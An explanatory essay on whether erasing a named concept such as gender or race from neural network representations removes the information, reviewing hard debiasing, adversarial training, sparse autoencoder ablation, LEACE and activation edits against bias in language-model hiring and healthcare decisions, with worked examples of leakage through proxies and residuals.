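# Does deleting a named concept from a model remove the information? Leakage through correlated concepts and residuals

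## What does it mean to delete a named concept from a model?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, into long lists of numbers and computes its answer from them. Some of those numbers carry information about properties that people have names for, such as the gender of the person a text describes or the presence of a bone spur in an x-ray. Deleting a named concept means editing the network's internal numbers to remove the information about one such property and leave the rest unchanged. People try this to stop a model from discriminating, to keep private attributes out of data they share, or to find out what a model relies on. The edit may not remove all the information about the property, because it targets only what somebody has found and labelled.

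A *representation* is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input at one of its layers. This list is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per number. A *concept* is a property of inputs that people have named and labelled, and a *concept label* is the value someone has recorded for a particular input, such as "female" for a biography. Labels can be crude or wrong, and a deletion method that learns from them can at best remove whatever predicts them.

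To find out whether a representation carries a concept, researchers train a *probe*, a classifier, usually a small one, that predicts the concept's label from the representation. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this as estimating the mutual information I(X;C), the average number of bits by which knowing the representation X reduces uncertainty about the concept C. Mutual information is zero only if X and C are independent. If a probe does well on examples it wasn't trained on, I(X;C) is above zero. A probe may do badly either because the information is absent or because that kind of probe can't extract it.

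Two concepts are *correlated* when knowing one changes the odds of the other. Most problems with deletion come from such correlations.

### The running example: biographies, professions and gender

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 short English biographies from the web, each opening with a sentence that states the person's occupation. They removed that sentence and trained classifiers to predict which of 28 occupations the person had from the remaining text. Professors account for 118,400 of the biographies and rappers for 1,406. The gender labels come from the pronouns in the text, a binary scheme that they concede erases people who do not fit it. Men make up 53.7% of the dataset, according to *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026). A probe that always answers "male" would therefore be right 53.7% of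 the time, so only a higher score is evidence of gender information.

Profession is the *main task* here, the prediction the model is meant to make. One reason to delete gender is that a classifier can miss a larger share of the women in a profession than of the men. The simplest classifier that De-Arteaga and colleagues trained correctly identified 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons. As a result, women made up 11.6% of the surgeons it identified, compared with 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. A recruiter who relied on it would start from a pool even more male than the profession. Gender words contributed to this gap. When the researchers removed first names and swapped pronouns and titles for those of the other gender, that classifier changed its answer for 5.5% of biographies, and another, built on averaged word vectors, did so for 12.2%.

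De-Arteaga and colleagues tried to remove gender from biographies by deleting first names and words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs", then retrained their profession classifier. Its accuracy stayed roughly the same and the gaps between men and women shrank, though they remained large for some occupations. They then tried to predict gender from the scrubbed biographies, using a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations so that occupation gave no hint. A classifier that recorded only which words occur reached 65.5% accuracy and a recurrent neural network reached 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The remaining words that best predicted gender were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The profession classifier trained on scrubbed text also put more weight on "women" than the one trained on the full text.

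De-Arteaga and colleagues compare this to orchestras that audition players behind a curtain and then discover that the sound of the players' shoes reveals their gender. So many words correlate with gender that the researchers thought it infeasible to delete them all.

Scrubbing edits the input, but concept deletion here means editing what happens inside the network, where there are no words to delete. Much of that work uses the same biographies. For instance, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an edit can remove gender from a classifier of professions.

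### Where the deletion happens

The most direct way to delete a concept such as gender is to edit the representation itself. A researcher finds a direction (a weighted sum of the representation's entries) that predicts gender, or several directions that span a *subspace*, and subtracts each representation's component along them.

> biography → representation → same representation without its gender direction → profession

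For a single direction v of length 1, the edited representation is x′ = x − (x·v)v, so every biography now measures zero along v. Removing one direction is rarely enough. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) repeatedly trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on and trained another, until the newest probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They had to remove 36 directions for a property with only two values, whether a word begins a phrase. Researchers call this kind of edit *concept erasure*, which means transforming a representation so that a chosen class of probes can no longer predict the concept.

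A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a list of labelled concepts, then computes its answer from that list alone. To delete a concept, a user performs a *concept intervention*, overwriting the concept's value in the list with a fixed one and having the model recompute its answer.

> knee x-ray → [joint space narrowing, **bone spurs: overwritten**, calcification, …] → severity of arthritis

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write such a model as f(g(x)), where g maps the input to the concepts and f maps the concepts to the answer. Their arthritis model has ten concepts that radiologists use, and their bird species model has 112, such as wing colour and beak shape. They intervened mostly to correct wrongly predicted concept values, but overwriting a concept's unit with a constant uses the same mechanism.

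A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites a model's representation as a sum of many learned directions, only a few of which are active at once. A *feature* is one of these directions together with its activation. Someone names a feature after looking at the texts that activate it, then deletes it by *ablation*, which means setting its activation to zero or to its average while the model runs.

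> biography → representation → thousands of features, **gender features set to zero**, plus a remainder → rebuilt representation → profession

A second network, the autoencoder, is needed because most single neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) hypothesizes that a layer may hold more features than it has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. The autoencoder therefore has many more directions than the layer has neurons. In Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a layer of 512 neurons yields more than 4,000 features.

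These methods use labels at different stages. Erasing a direction or training a bottleneck requires labelled examples from the start. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, and people then name the ones they inspect. They have no reason to switch off a feature if they haven't noticed its connection with gender.

### How the information can survive

*Leakage* is information that a representation contains even though an edit was meant to remove it or the label on one of its parts implies it is absent. Information leaks through three main routes.

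One is a nonlinear trace of the deleted concept itself. In an invented example, one entry of the representation is close to 0 for every man, while for women it is close to +2 half the time and close to −2 the other half. The average is 0 for both groups, so logistic regression, the usual linear probe, gives every biography the same score. A probe that squares the entry separates the groups perfectly. The layers that follow a representation in a neural network are also nonlinear, so they could use such a trace. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, note that even LEACE, an erasure method with a mathematical guarantee against linear predictors, does not prevent nonlinear ones from recovering the concept.

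Information about a deleted concept can also remain in *proxy concepts*, which are different concepts that are correlated with the deleted one and so help to predict it. Mentioning a husband is a proxy for gender. So is profession, which the classifier is supposed to keep. About 46% of all the biographies describe women, compared with about 15% of the surgeons' biographies, so knowing that a person is a surgeon helps to predict the person's gender. If the profession Y can be read off the representation X without error, then I(X;C) is at least as large as I(Y;C), which is above zero whenever professions differ in their share of women. An edit that reduces I(X;C) to zero must therefore lose some accuracy on professions.

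He and colleagues therefore divide the leakage into two parts. *Imputation* is what the main-task label alone reveals about the concept. *Conditional leakage* is what the representation adds among inputs that share a main-task label, such as information about gender among surgeons. Removing imputation would mean giving up the main task, but a method can reasonably aim to remove conditional leakage. The 65.5% and 68.2% that De-Arteaga and colleagues measured on scrubbed biographies are conditional leakage, because their sample held profession constant.

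The last route is the *residual*, the part of a representation that the named concepts or features do not account for. A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds a representation exactly. In the autoencoders trained for *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), the error was 1% to 15% of the variance, and researchers who ablate features commonly leave that error in place. Bottleneck models have a residual whenever their designer adds a path from the input to the answer that skips the concepts. Koh and colleagues warn that a user of such a model cannot intervene on one concept in isolation. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) describes how to prune a concept's dimension out of a network altogether, but predicts that even this will leave a lasting and perhaps detectable imprint on the remaining dimensions.

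These routes overlap in practice. The mention of a husband may be encoded in an unnamed feature, which makes it both a proxy and part of the residual.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Evidence that a deletion worked usually addresses one of four questions: whether a probe can still predict the concept, whether the model uses it, whether the model's output shows it, and what else the edit harmed. A good result on one question doesn't guarantee a good result on the others.

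Elazar and colleagues distinguished whether information is present from whether the model uses it in BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. A linear probe on BERT's representations could tell whether a word begins a phrase 85.1% of the time, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. But removing the directions that carried this property barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. The information was present, but BERT did not use it at that point in the network. The researchers suggest that earlier layers may already have finished using it. By contrast, removing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut the accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) also reports that models encode linguistic properties that their main task does not require.

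Conversely, if a probe scores no better than chance, we can safely conclude that the model isn't using the information only if the probe is at least as capable as the layers that come after the representation. A linear probe in the middle of a deep network doesn't meet this condition, so Elazar and colleagues go too far when they write that a chance-level score means the model cannot be using the information.

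A model's output can become less biased while its representations still encode gender. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained a language model on Bias in Bios after subsampling the data so that each profession had equal numbers of men and women. They measured bias as the correlation between a profession's share of women and the gap in how often the model correctly identified that profession for women and for men. Balancing the data reduced this correlation from 0.76 to 0.32, but a probe could still extract gender almost as easily as before. The extractability score fell only from 4.12 to 3.57, compared with 1.70 after training on scrubbed text. When they froze the network and retrained only the final classification layer on the original data, the correlation rose back to 0.70. An auditor who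 looked only at the model's answers would have passed it, but another team reusing its representations would have got most of the bias back.

The output can also be measured in more than one way. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) distinguishes gaps in performance, which can't be measured without the correct answers, from the effect of gender on the predictions, whether or not they are correct.

The last thing to measure is *collateral damage*, the loss of information or performance on other concepts or tasks. An edit that set every representation to zero would pass any test of whether the concept is gone, so passing such a test means little unless the damage is also measured. Elazar and colleagues measured it in two ways. To remove the grammatical role of each word, they had to remove 738 directions, which reduced BERT's word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%. Removing 738 random directions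 reduced it to 12.3%, so we can learn little about grammar from most of that drop. They also gave the true grammatical roles back to the edited model and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, which suggests that the edit had also removed other information.

Sparse autoencoder features are narrower than 738 directions, but editing one can still affect other concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used artificial sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. Most features responded to only one of these concepts, but changing the activation of the best feature for one concept often shifted the others as well. A feature can therefore look specific in every correlation and still cause side effects when edited. *MANCE* (2026) accounts for such side effects by fixing in advance how much accuracy an edit may lose on a set of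 control concepts, then comparing how much of the target each erasure method removes within that limit.

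## Do debiased representations still reveal the concept?

Deleting gender from a representation leaves its proxies in place, and several weak proxies together can predict gender well. Suppose each proxy matches a person's gender 80% of the time, and the proxies err independently among people of the same gender. A majority vote of three proxies is right when at least two are right, which has probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%. With five proxies, the vote is right 94.2% of the time. Deleting one of the five achieves little, because a vote of the other four, with ties settled by a coin toss, is still right 89.6% of the time.

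Real proxies overlap, which usually makes the vote less accurate. If all the proxies always agreed, the vote would be 80% accurate, the same as a single proxy. Suppose instead that the proxies are copies of one another for a random half of people and err independently for the rest. Three proxies then reach 84.8% and five reach 87.1%, but adding more never raises accuracy above 90%. However, three proxies whose errors never coincide recover gender perfectly, because at most one of them is wrong about any person.

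Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, measured this kind of accumulation on résumés without names. They generated 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of one gender and ethnicity. They asked Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, to guess the candidate's gender and scored it by F1, a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 when every guess is right. With languages alone the score was 0.474, about chance. Adding activities raised it to 0.774, then volunteering to 0.861 and hobbies to 0.980. For ethnicity, languages alone gave a score of about 0.97, and the other cues added almost nothing. The researchers picked their cues from stereotypes, such as building custom PCs for men and baking pastries for women, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less.

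The cues can also be words with no obvious link to the deleted concept. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports that gender could still be recovered from German résumés written by language models, even after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording. The words that indicated gender included *Fachkraft* (skilled worker), *Sport* and *ergebnisorientiert* (goal-oriented).

### Removing the gender direction from word embeddings

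The best-known early attempt to delete gender targeted word embeddings. A *word embedding* gives each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that occur around it, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied a 300-dimensional embedding trained on Google News. Simple arithmetic on its vectors produces the analogy in the title. The paper's remedy, hard debiasing, has three steps.

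1. **Identify the gender direction.** They took ten pairs such as she–he and mother–father, computed the difference between the two vectors in each pair, and found the single direction g that explains most of the variation among those differences.
2. **Neutralize.** From every word that is not gendered by definition, they subtracted the component along g, then rescaled the result to length 1.
3. **Equalize.** For each gendered pair, such as grandmother and grandfather, they replaced the parts outside g with their average and placed the two words symmetrically along g. "Babysit" is then equally close to both.

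Before the edit, occupation words had an average absolute component of 0.08 along g. The edit sets this component to zero by construction. Bolukbasi and colleagues also described *indirect bias*, a gendered association between two words that should both be neutral. For example, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football". They measured how much of a similarity was due to gender as the fraction that disappears when g is removed, which was 67% for "softball" and "receptionist". After the edit this measure is always zero, so it can't detect any gendered association that remains. After debiasing, "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress" were no longer among the five occupations most associated with softball, but "bookkeeper" still was.

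Removing g changes the rest of the geometry very little. The similarity of two words is w·v = (w·g)(v·g) + w⊥·v⊥, where w⊥ and v⊥ are the parts orthogonal to g, and removing g deletes only the first term. For two occupations with the average component of 0.08 along g, that term is 0.0064, on a scale where identical words score 1. "Nurse" moves away from "she" but stays next to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

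Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether those neighbours still reveal gender. They examined hard debiasing and GN-GloVe, an embedding that Zhao and colleagues trained in 2018 to concentrate gender in its last coordinate, which users can drop. They set aside words such as "mother" and "queen", then labelled each remaining word male or female by its component along the he–she direction in an ordinary embedding. In one test, they sorted the 1,000 most gendered words into two clusters without using the labels. In another, they trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. They also counted the male-leaning words among each word's nearest neighbours and correlated that count with the word's original bias.

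| Test | Hard debiasing, before | After | GN-GloVe, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts gender | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would score 50% on the first two tests. The "before" figures for GN-GloVe come from a standard embedding trained on the same text. Gonen and Goldberg also checked whether women's and men's first names were still associated with different topics: family or career, arts or mathematics, and arts or science. All three associations remained statistically significant in both debiased embeddings, though one only narrowly (p = 0.0467).

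The clustering result is the most informative because k-means separates two clusters with a flat boundary, so the gender information it found was still linear. Hard debiasing had removed one direction that predicts gender but left others. Later methods remove every linear trace at once.

The figures overstate how gendered a typical word remains, because Gonen and Goldberg ran the clustering and the classifier on the most gendered words in the vocabulary. Some of the grouping is also legitimate. "Mums" and "breastfeeding", both among the most female words, would belong together even in an unbiased embedding. Gonen and Goldberg plausibly argue that a résumé classifier would have ample opportunity to pick up such cues, but they did not train one to test this.

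### Training against an adversary

One can also train the network to keep the concept out of its representation, instead of editing the representation afterwards. In *adversarial training*, an encoder turns the text into a representation, one classifier predicts the main task from it, and a second classifier, the adversary, predicts the concept. The adversary is trained to predict the concept well, while the encoder is trained to make the main task's loss small and the adversary's loss large. If the adversary ends up doing no better than chance, the concept appears to be gone.

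Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, checked this by freezing the encoder after training and fitting a new classifier to its representations. The two main tasks were predicting a tweet's sentiment and whether it mentioned another user. The concepts were the author's race, gender and age. The race labels came from an automatic method based on location and wording, so they largely reflect dialect. Each dataset contained equal numbers of every combination of task label and concept label, so knowing the task label did not help predict the concept.

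After 50 rounds of training on sentiment, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, no better than chance. The fresh classifier, with the same architecture and data, reached 56.0%, compared with 64.5% when no adversary was used, so the adversarial training removed only some of the information. Sentiment accuracy fell from 67.4% to 64.7%. On the mention task, race leakage fell from 71.5% to 63.1%, gender from 60.1% to 58.5% and age from 59.4% to 57.3%.

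A classifier that is 56% accurate on single tweets can be more accurate about an author when it combines many of their tweets. If the errors were independent from tweet to tweet, a majority vote over 100 tweets by the same author would be right almost 90% of the time. Errors on one person's tweets are surely correlated, so the true figure would be lower. The fresh classifier was also more accurate, at 59.7%, on tweets that were not used in the adversarial training.

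Elazar and Goldberg found the gap between the two classifiers surprising. They ruled out overfitting, in which the encoder hides the concept only in the examples it was trained on, because fresh classifiers still recovered the concepts from the training tweets with 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy. Rare words may explain part of the gap. The tweets that fresh classifiers consistently got right contained rarer words than the others, and training had adjusted the vectors for those words only a few times. Another likely reason is that the encoder kept changing while the adversary trained, whereas the fresh classifier trained on a fixed encoder, in which case the adversary's score shows only that it couldn't adapt quickly enough.

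Elazar and Goldberg strengthened the adversary by making it larger, giving it more weight and using several at once, which helped a little. Five adversaries reduced race leakage on the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn sentiment. When race correlated with sentiment in the training data, leakage started higher, at 73.5%. Five adversaries reduced it to 58.6%, while sentiment accuracy dropped from 79.5% to 71.5%. Even here, the fresh classifier worked on balanced data, so it could not have been inferring race from sentiment. He and colleagues' term for this is conditional leakage.

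### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Since 2025, tests on large language models have mostly measured the models' decisions rather than what a classifier can recover from their representations. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs, using real résumés that differed only in names and pronouns. When told not to discriminate, the models treated the groups nearly equally, but they did so less when the prompt also included text from a real company's careers page. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap in interview rates grew from about 2 percentage points to 11, in favour of Black candidates.

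Karvonen and Marks then edited the four models whose internals they could access. At each layer, they averaged the representations of texts that signalled each race, took the difference between the averages, divided each entry by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a race direction u. They also computed b, the midpoint between the two groups' average components along u. While the model ran, they replaced every representation v with

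> v′ = v − ((v·u) − b)u

and did the same for gender, at every layer and every word. All candidates therefore get the same neutral value b along u. Setting the component to zero, as plain projection does, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers in early trials.

They learned the directions from short synthetic texts that signalled race and gender through names. To test whether the edit also worked on proxies, they replaced the names on the résumés with an alumni group from one of four colleges. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black colleges, while Georgetown and Emory have mostly White students. The table below gives the racial gap in interview rates in percentage points, averaged over four anti-discrimination instructions, with the favoured group in brackets. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

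| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Largest gap after, any one instruction | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 7.6 (Black) | 1.0 (White) | 2.7 | −0.10 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 7.6 (Black) | 2.2 (White) | 4.5 | −3.71 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 2.6 (Black) | 1.0 (Black) | 1.8 | −1.11 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.4 (Black) | 0.3 (Black) | 0.9 | −0.48 |

So the edit held for a cue it had never been fitted to, which is good evidence against the view that any surviving proxy undoes a deletion. The proxy arithmetic describes what a classifier can recover when trained for that purpose, whereas a finished language model combines proxies only in the ways it has already learned. If it turns "Howard" into the same race direction that it uses for names, neutralizing that direction at every layer blocks the inference, even though the word "Howard" is still there. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*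 (2026) supports this with a converse result, that erasure learned from people's descriptions of themselves often reduced bias at least as well as erasure learned from explicit demographic labels.

However, each résumé carried one strong cue, whereas Tan and colleagues used many weak ones. College names also signal prestige and region, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge. They measured interview decisions and did not test whether a newly trained classifier could still find race in the edited representations. They write that the edit is meant to neutralize race's influence on decisions without necessarily erasing the concept. Orgad and colleagues found that gender bias mostly returned when they retrained a model's last layer, and racial bias might return in the same way here.

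The edit also raised acceptance rates for both racial groups. In the test with names, Gemma-3 12B originally accepted 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates, averaged over the four instructions. After the edit, it accepted 67% of each. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates primarily to correcting bias, but that does not explain why both groups ended up above the higher original rate. Under one instruction, the model's gender gap grew from 3.6 points to 5.4.

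### Edits that did not carry over

Other attempts have been less robust. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, gave small language models invented university applicants whose names suggested their race. In Gemma 2B, they searched for a subspace where copying the contents from one applicant to another would change the decision exactly as swapping the names would. In the best subspace, which had 500 of the layer's 2,048 dimensions, this worked 85% of the time. They then replaced every applicant's values in that subspace with the average over all races.

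The bias score measures how much decisions varied across four races for applicants with identical qualifications, on a scale from 0 to 50. Averaging the subspace reduced the score from 13.54 to 5.75 for admissions, and averaging the same subspace reduced it from 7.28 to 2.67 for hiring. But when the applicant's profile was a bulleted list instead of prose, the edited model's acceptance rate fell from 41% to about 4%. The bias score also fell, from 9.50 to 3.11, but only because the model rejected nearly all applicants of every race. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging the subspace did hardly better than averaging the entire representation.

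Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, got a similarly mixed result with sparse autoencoder features. When they asked Gemma-2 2B to invent a patient who abuses cocaine, the patient was Black 88% of the time. Switching off one feature for Black identity reduced this to 46%, compared with 64% for an instruction to avoid stereotypes. In more realistic tasks, such as judging from hospital notes whether a patient was at risk of a condition, they switched off all seven or nine features they had identified with race. This changed the model's leaning towards "yes" by at most 2.9%, and it did not change the racial gap in three of the five tasks. The instruction reduced the gap in four of the five.

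Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex tasks race may be spread out and entangled with clinical concepts. Their feature for Black identity also responded to cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds, so many of the model's clinical concepts are proxies for race. It is hard to say why Karvonen and Marks succeeded where the other two edits failed. They edited every layer and every word, while Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last word of the prompt, and Ahsan and Wallace could switch off only the features that somebody had recognised as racial. The models and tasks also differed. I would lean towards the breadth of the edit as the explanation, but Ahsan and Wallace also tried five layers at once and saw no improvement.

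### What a probe and a decision can each miss

A probe can find gender in a representation even if the model's decisions don't depend on it. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese job applications and found that they favoured women. Removing the candidate's name eliminated nearly all of the effect, but telling the models to ignore gender didn't reduce it in any of them. Any other hints of gender in the applications therefore made little difference to the scores.

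Even when decisions differ, the cause can be something other than the decoded concept. In the Singapore experiment, Tan and colleagues found that 18 models tended to rank Chinese and Caucasian men highest. But a model that ranks a robotics club member higher may be responding to technical interest rather than gender. To isolate one cue, the researchers compared résumés that differed only in the languages listed, for jobs that required no particular language. The version associated with Chinese candidates won most often in all four models tested, which is harder to explain by skill.

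Conversely, a model may still encode the concept even when its decisions are equal across groups. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models and found that the racial gap in OpenAI's models shifted from 2.12 points in favour of White candidates in 2023 to 0.61 points in favour of Black candidates in 2024, with no detectable gap in 2026. Yet *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026), which covers 29 models and 177 occupations, reports that models still favour female and Black candidates and penalise disabled ones. Finding no gap for one model, on one attribute and one kind of job, is weak evidence about the others.

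A test's result also depends on how the prompt signals the attribute. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave uniformly positive or sanitised descriptions when the prompt named a racial group, but produced negative associations when the text was in African American English. An audit that only named the group would have missed the bias. But *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when the prompt named the dialect, and also when models compared two texts rather than judging each alone.

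A model can also treat groups equally in the wrong way, as Nguyen and Tan's edited model did by rejecting nearly everyone. A better standard is the answer the model gives when it never receives the information. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) applied this standard to prompts. Instructions to ignore race and gender mostly reduced the gaps between groups, but they moved the models' answers further from those they gave when race and gender were missing. The jump in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rates could be the same kind of failure. Comparing its answers with those it gives without the information would reveal such a failure, which a comparison between groups does not detect.

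## What does a proof of linear erasure guarantee?

Hard debiasing removed only one of the directions that predict gender. In *LEACE* (short for "least-squares concept erasure"), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) derived a formula that removes everything a linear predictor could use to predict a concept. They also proved that no other edit of the same kind changes the representation less.

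The proof is sound, but it is easy to overstate what it guarantees. For example, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) describes LEACE as making a two-valued concept no easier to predict than a coin toss. The theorem guarantees less than that, as a representation with only four possible values can show.

### What linear guardedness means

A linear predictor computes c + Ax from a representation x, where A holds its weights and c is a constant. A constant predictor gives the same answer for every x, such as the share of women in the data. A representation *linearly guards* a concept if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. A *loss* is a penalty for bad predictions, and it is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions never exceeds the average of their penalties. The loss used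 to train logistic regression is convex, but the number of wrong answers is not.

Belrose and colleagues proved that these conditions are equivalent:

1. The representation linearly guards the concept.
2. Every group that the concept defines has the same mean representation.
3. Every entry of the representation has zero covariance with the concept.
4. Every linear predictor has the same average output in every group.

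The second and third conditions express the same fact. Let Zⱼ be 1 for members of group j and 0 for everyone else. Then

> Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Zⱼ = 1) × (E[Xᵢ | Zⱼ = 1] − E[Xᵢ]),

which is zero exactly when the group's mean equals the overall mean.

Equal means defeat every linear predictor because of Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Take gender as the concept. The average loss over the women is at least the loss of the average prediction for women, because the loss is convex. That average prediction is the same as the prediction for the women's mean representation, because the predictor is linear. The same holds for men. If the two means coincide, both averages are the same number, and a constant predictor that always gave this number would do at least as well:

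> E[L(c + AX, Z)] ≥ E[L(c + A·E[X | Z], Z)] = E[L(c + A·E[X], Z)]

Conversely, if the means differ, some linear predictor beats the best constant prediction. If logistic regression starts from that constant, with all its weights at zero, the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights is −Cov(X, Z). The covariance is nonzero when the means differ, so a small step in the direction of Cov(X, Z) lowers the loss.

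For a two-valued concept, the two means differ along a single direction δ, so an edit needs to remove only one dimension. A blog post by EleutherAI, which led the work on LEACE, shows that the weights of any linear predictor that beats a constant must point at least partly along δ. Bolukbasi and colleagues took their gender direction from ten word pairs, and there was no guarantee that it would match δ for the rest of the vocabulary. With 18 parts of speech, the means differ along at most 17 directions, and LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT. Iterative nullspace projection, the repeated-probe method that Elazar and colleagues used, removed 360 and still left the parts of speech detectable.

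### How LEACE edits a representation

Many edits would make the group means equal. LEACE finds the one that moves representations least, measured by the average squared distance, in three steps:

1. **Whiten.** Subtract the mean, then rescale the representation so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated.
2. **Project.** Find the directions that covary with the concept in this rescaled space, and take the representation's component along them.
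3. **Unwhiten.** Convert that component back to the original scale and subtract it from the representation.

The formula is

> r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]),

where W is the whitening matrix (the inverse square root of the representation's covariance matrix Σ), W⁺ reverses it, and P is the projection in the second step. For a two-valued concept, if Σ is invertible, this simplifies to

> r(x) = x − [w·(x − E[X]) / (w·δ)] δ, with w = Σ⁻¹δ.

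LEACE thus measures the concept along one direction, w, and subtracts along another, δ, whereas an orthogonal projection uses the same direction for both. Belrose and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a representation whose first entry, x₁, is unrelated to the concept z and whose second entry is x₁ + z. Deleting the second entry removes z, with a mean squared change to the representation of 2. LEACE replaces the second entry with x₁, which also removes z but reduces the mean squared change to 1.

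In a test on BERT's representations of the Bias in Bios texts, LEACE left logistic regression unable to do better than guess a person's gender. A profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between how often it correctly identified women and men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the edited representations raised its accuracy to 78.1%, but it also raised the gap to 0.158. This undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap, even though the edited representations were linearly guarded.

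### A representation with four values

Suppose that a main-task label y and a concept z are each +1 or −1 equally often and agree 90% of the time. The representation is x = (y, z), so its second entry is the concept and its first entry is a proxy. Deleting only the second entry would leave y, whose covariance with z is 0.8, so LEACE has to change both entries. The means of the two groups differ in the direction (0.8, 1), and the direction w picks out z itself. The result is

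> r(x) = (y, z) − z(0.8, 1) = (y − 0.8z, 0).

The table lists the values of the first entry, u = y − 0.8z.

| y | z | Share of cases | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 45% | 0.2 |
| +1 | −1 | 5% | 1.8 |
| −1 | +1 | 5% | −1.8 |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | −0.2 |

The mean of u is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0 when z = +1, and it is also 0 when z = −1. The covariance between u and z is therefore zero. A trained logistic probe gives every case a 50% chance of being in each group, so by that test LEACE has erased the concept completely.

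Yet the edit has destroyed no information about z. Each value of u occurs with only one value of z, so u determines z exactly. Even a linear rule, guessing that z has the same sign as u, is right 90% of the time, because the sign of u always equals y.

A rule can be this accurate without achieving a lower loss than a constant prediction because convex losses also depend on how wrong each prediction is. Here u is on the correct side of zero by 0.2 in nine cases out of ten and on the wrong side by 1.8 in the tenth, so these distances cancel on average. If a logistic model used u directly as its log-odds, its average loss would be 0.734, compared with 0.693 for always predicting 50%. Minimizing the loss therefore drives the weight on u to zero, and training does not produce the accurate rule. If y and z agreed 99% of the time, LEACE would leave a linear rule that is 99% accurate. It could never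 leave one that is always right, because such a rule would put the two groups' means on opposite sides of its boundary, and LEACE makes those means equal.

Conversely, a classifier can be perfectly accurate even though its loss is barely lower than a constant predictor's. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes one that always gives the correct answer a probability just above one half. A loss close to the constant predictor's on real data therefore doesn't show that accuracy is close to chance.

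The fourth condition, equal average outputs, has a similar limitation. Belrose and colleagues call it statistical parity, a term that usually refers to equal rates of decisions. In the example, both groups have an average score of 0, but an employer who interviewed everyone with a positive u would see 90% of one group and 10% of the other. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that such selection gaps are small if the groups are equal in size and the erasure method keeps every linear classifier's accuracy near chance, but LEACE does not guarantee near-chance accuracy.

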